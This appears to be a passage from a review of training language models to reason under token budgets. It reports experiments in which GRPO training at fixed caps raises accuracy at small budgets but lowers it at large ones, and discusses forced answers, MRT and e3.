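Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check a short answer. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) also evaluates forced answers on trip-planning tasks, giving each plan a quality score. Rewarding progress on such tasks would depend on how well the score reflects the quality of a half-finished plan.

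### What a fixed budget does to larger ones

Recent experiments strengthen the case for training across budgets. In *Budget Internalization* (November 2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO under fixed token caps and tested them with much larger allowances. On AIME problems, Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4,000-token cap beat the original model by 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens but trailed it by 30.2 at 64,000. With the larger allowance, the trained model still averaged only about 5,000 tokens, while the original averaged 27,000. In all 18 runs, covering three model families and three random seeds, the trained model led at its training cap and trailed with a larger allowance.

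The researchers then tried to make the trained model continue, a test missing from the earlier length-penalty experiments. They removed its closing marker and answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't change, so training had apparently done more than make the model stop sooner. However, the model wrote only about 2,600 extra tokens, far fewer than the original model would have used.

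Several changes to the training preserved more of the accuracy at large budgets, but each gave up accuracy near the cap. These results are for an 8,000-token cap:

| Training | AIME accuracy at 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forced answers for truncated rollouts | 7.0% | 77.2% |

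The last row comes closest to anytime training. When the program forces an answer at the cap, a long rollout can still earn a reward, so the model keeps its long reasoning. But the model then has little incentive to finish within 8,000 tokens, and the test at that budget didn't force answers. The 7.0% therefore understates what the model could do in a system that does force them. This version also rewarded answers at only one cap, so the model had no incentive to reach them earlier.

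Another experiment is relevant to the supervised version of MRT. Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on traces cut at 4,096 tokens and followed by a correct forced answer, and its accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell to 40.4%. Fine-tuning on traces that had ended naturally within about the same length raised accuracy to 83.0%. MRT cuts traces where accuracy peaks rather than at a fixed length, which may be less harmful, but it also trains the model on reasoning that stops where the model would have continued.

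*e3* (2025) raised the difficulty of the training problems and the token budget together. Models trained this way learned to explore within a trace and kept improving beyond their training budget more than models only prompted to continue. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training across several budgets or telling the model how much computation it has, but leave open whether either would keep the gains at small budgets without the losses at large ones.
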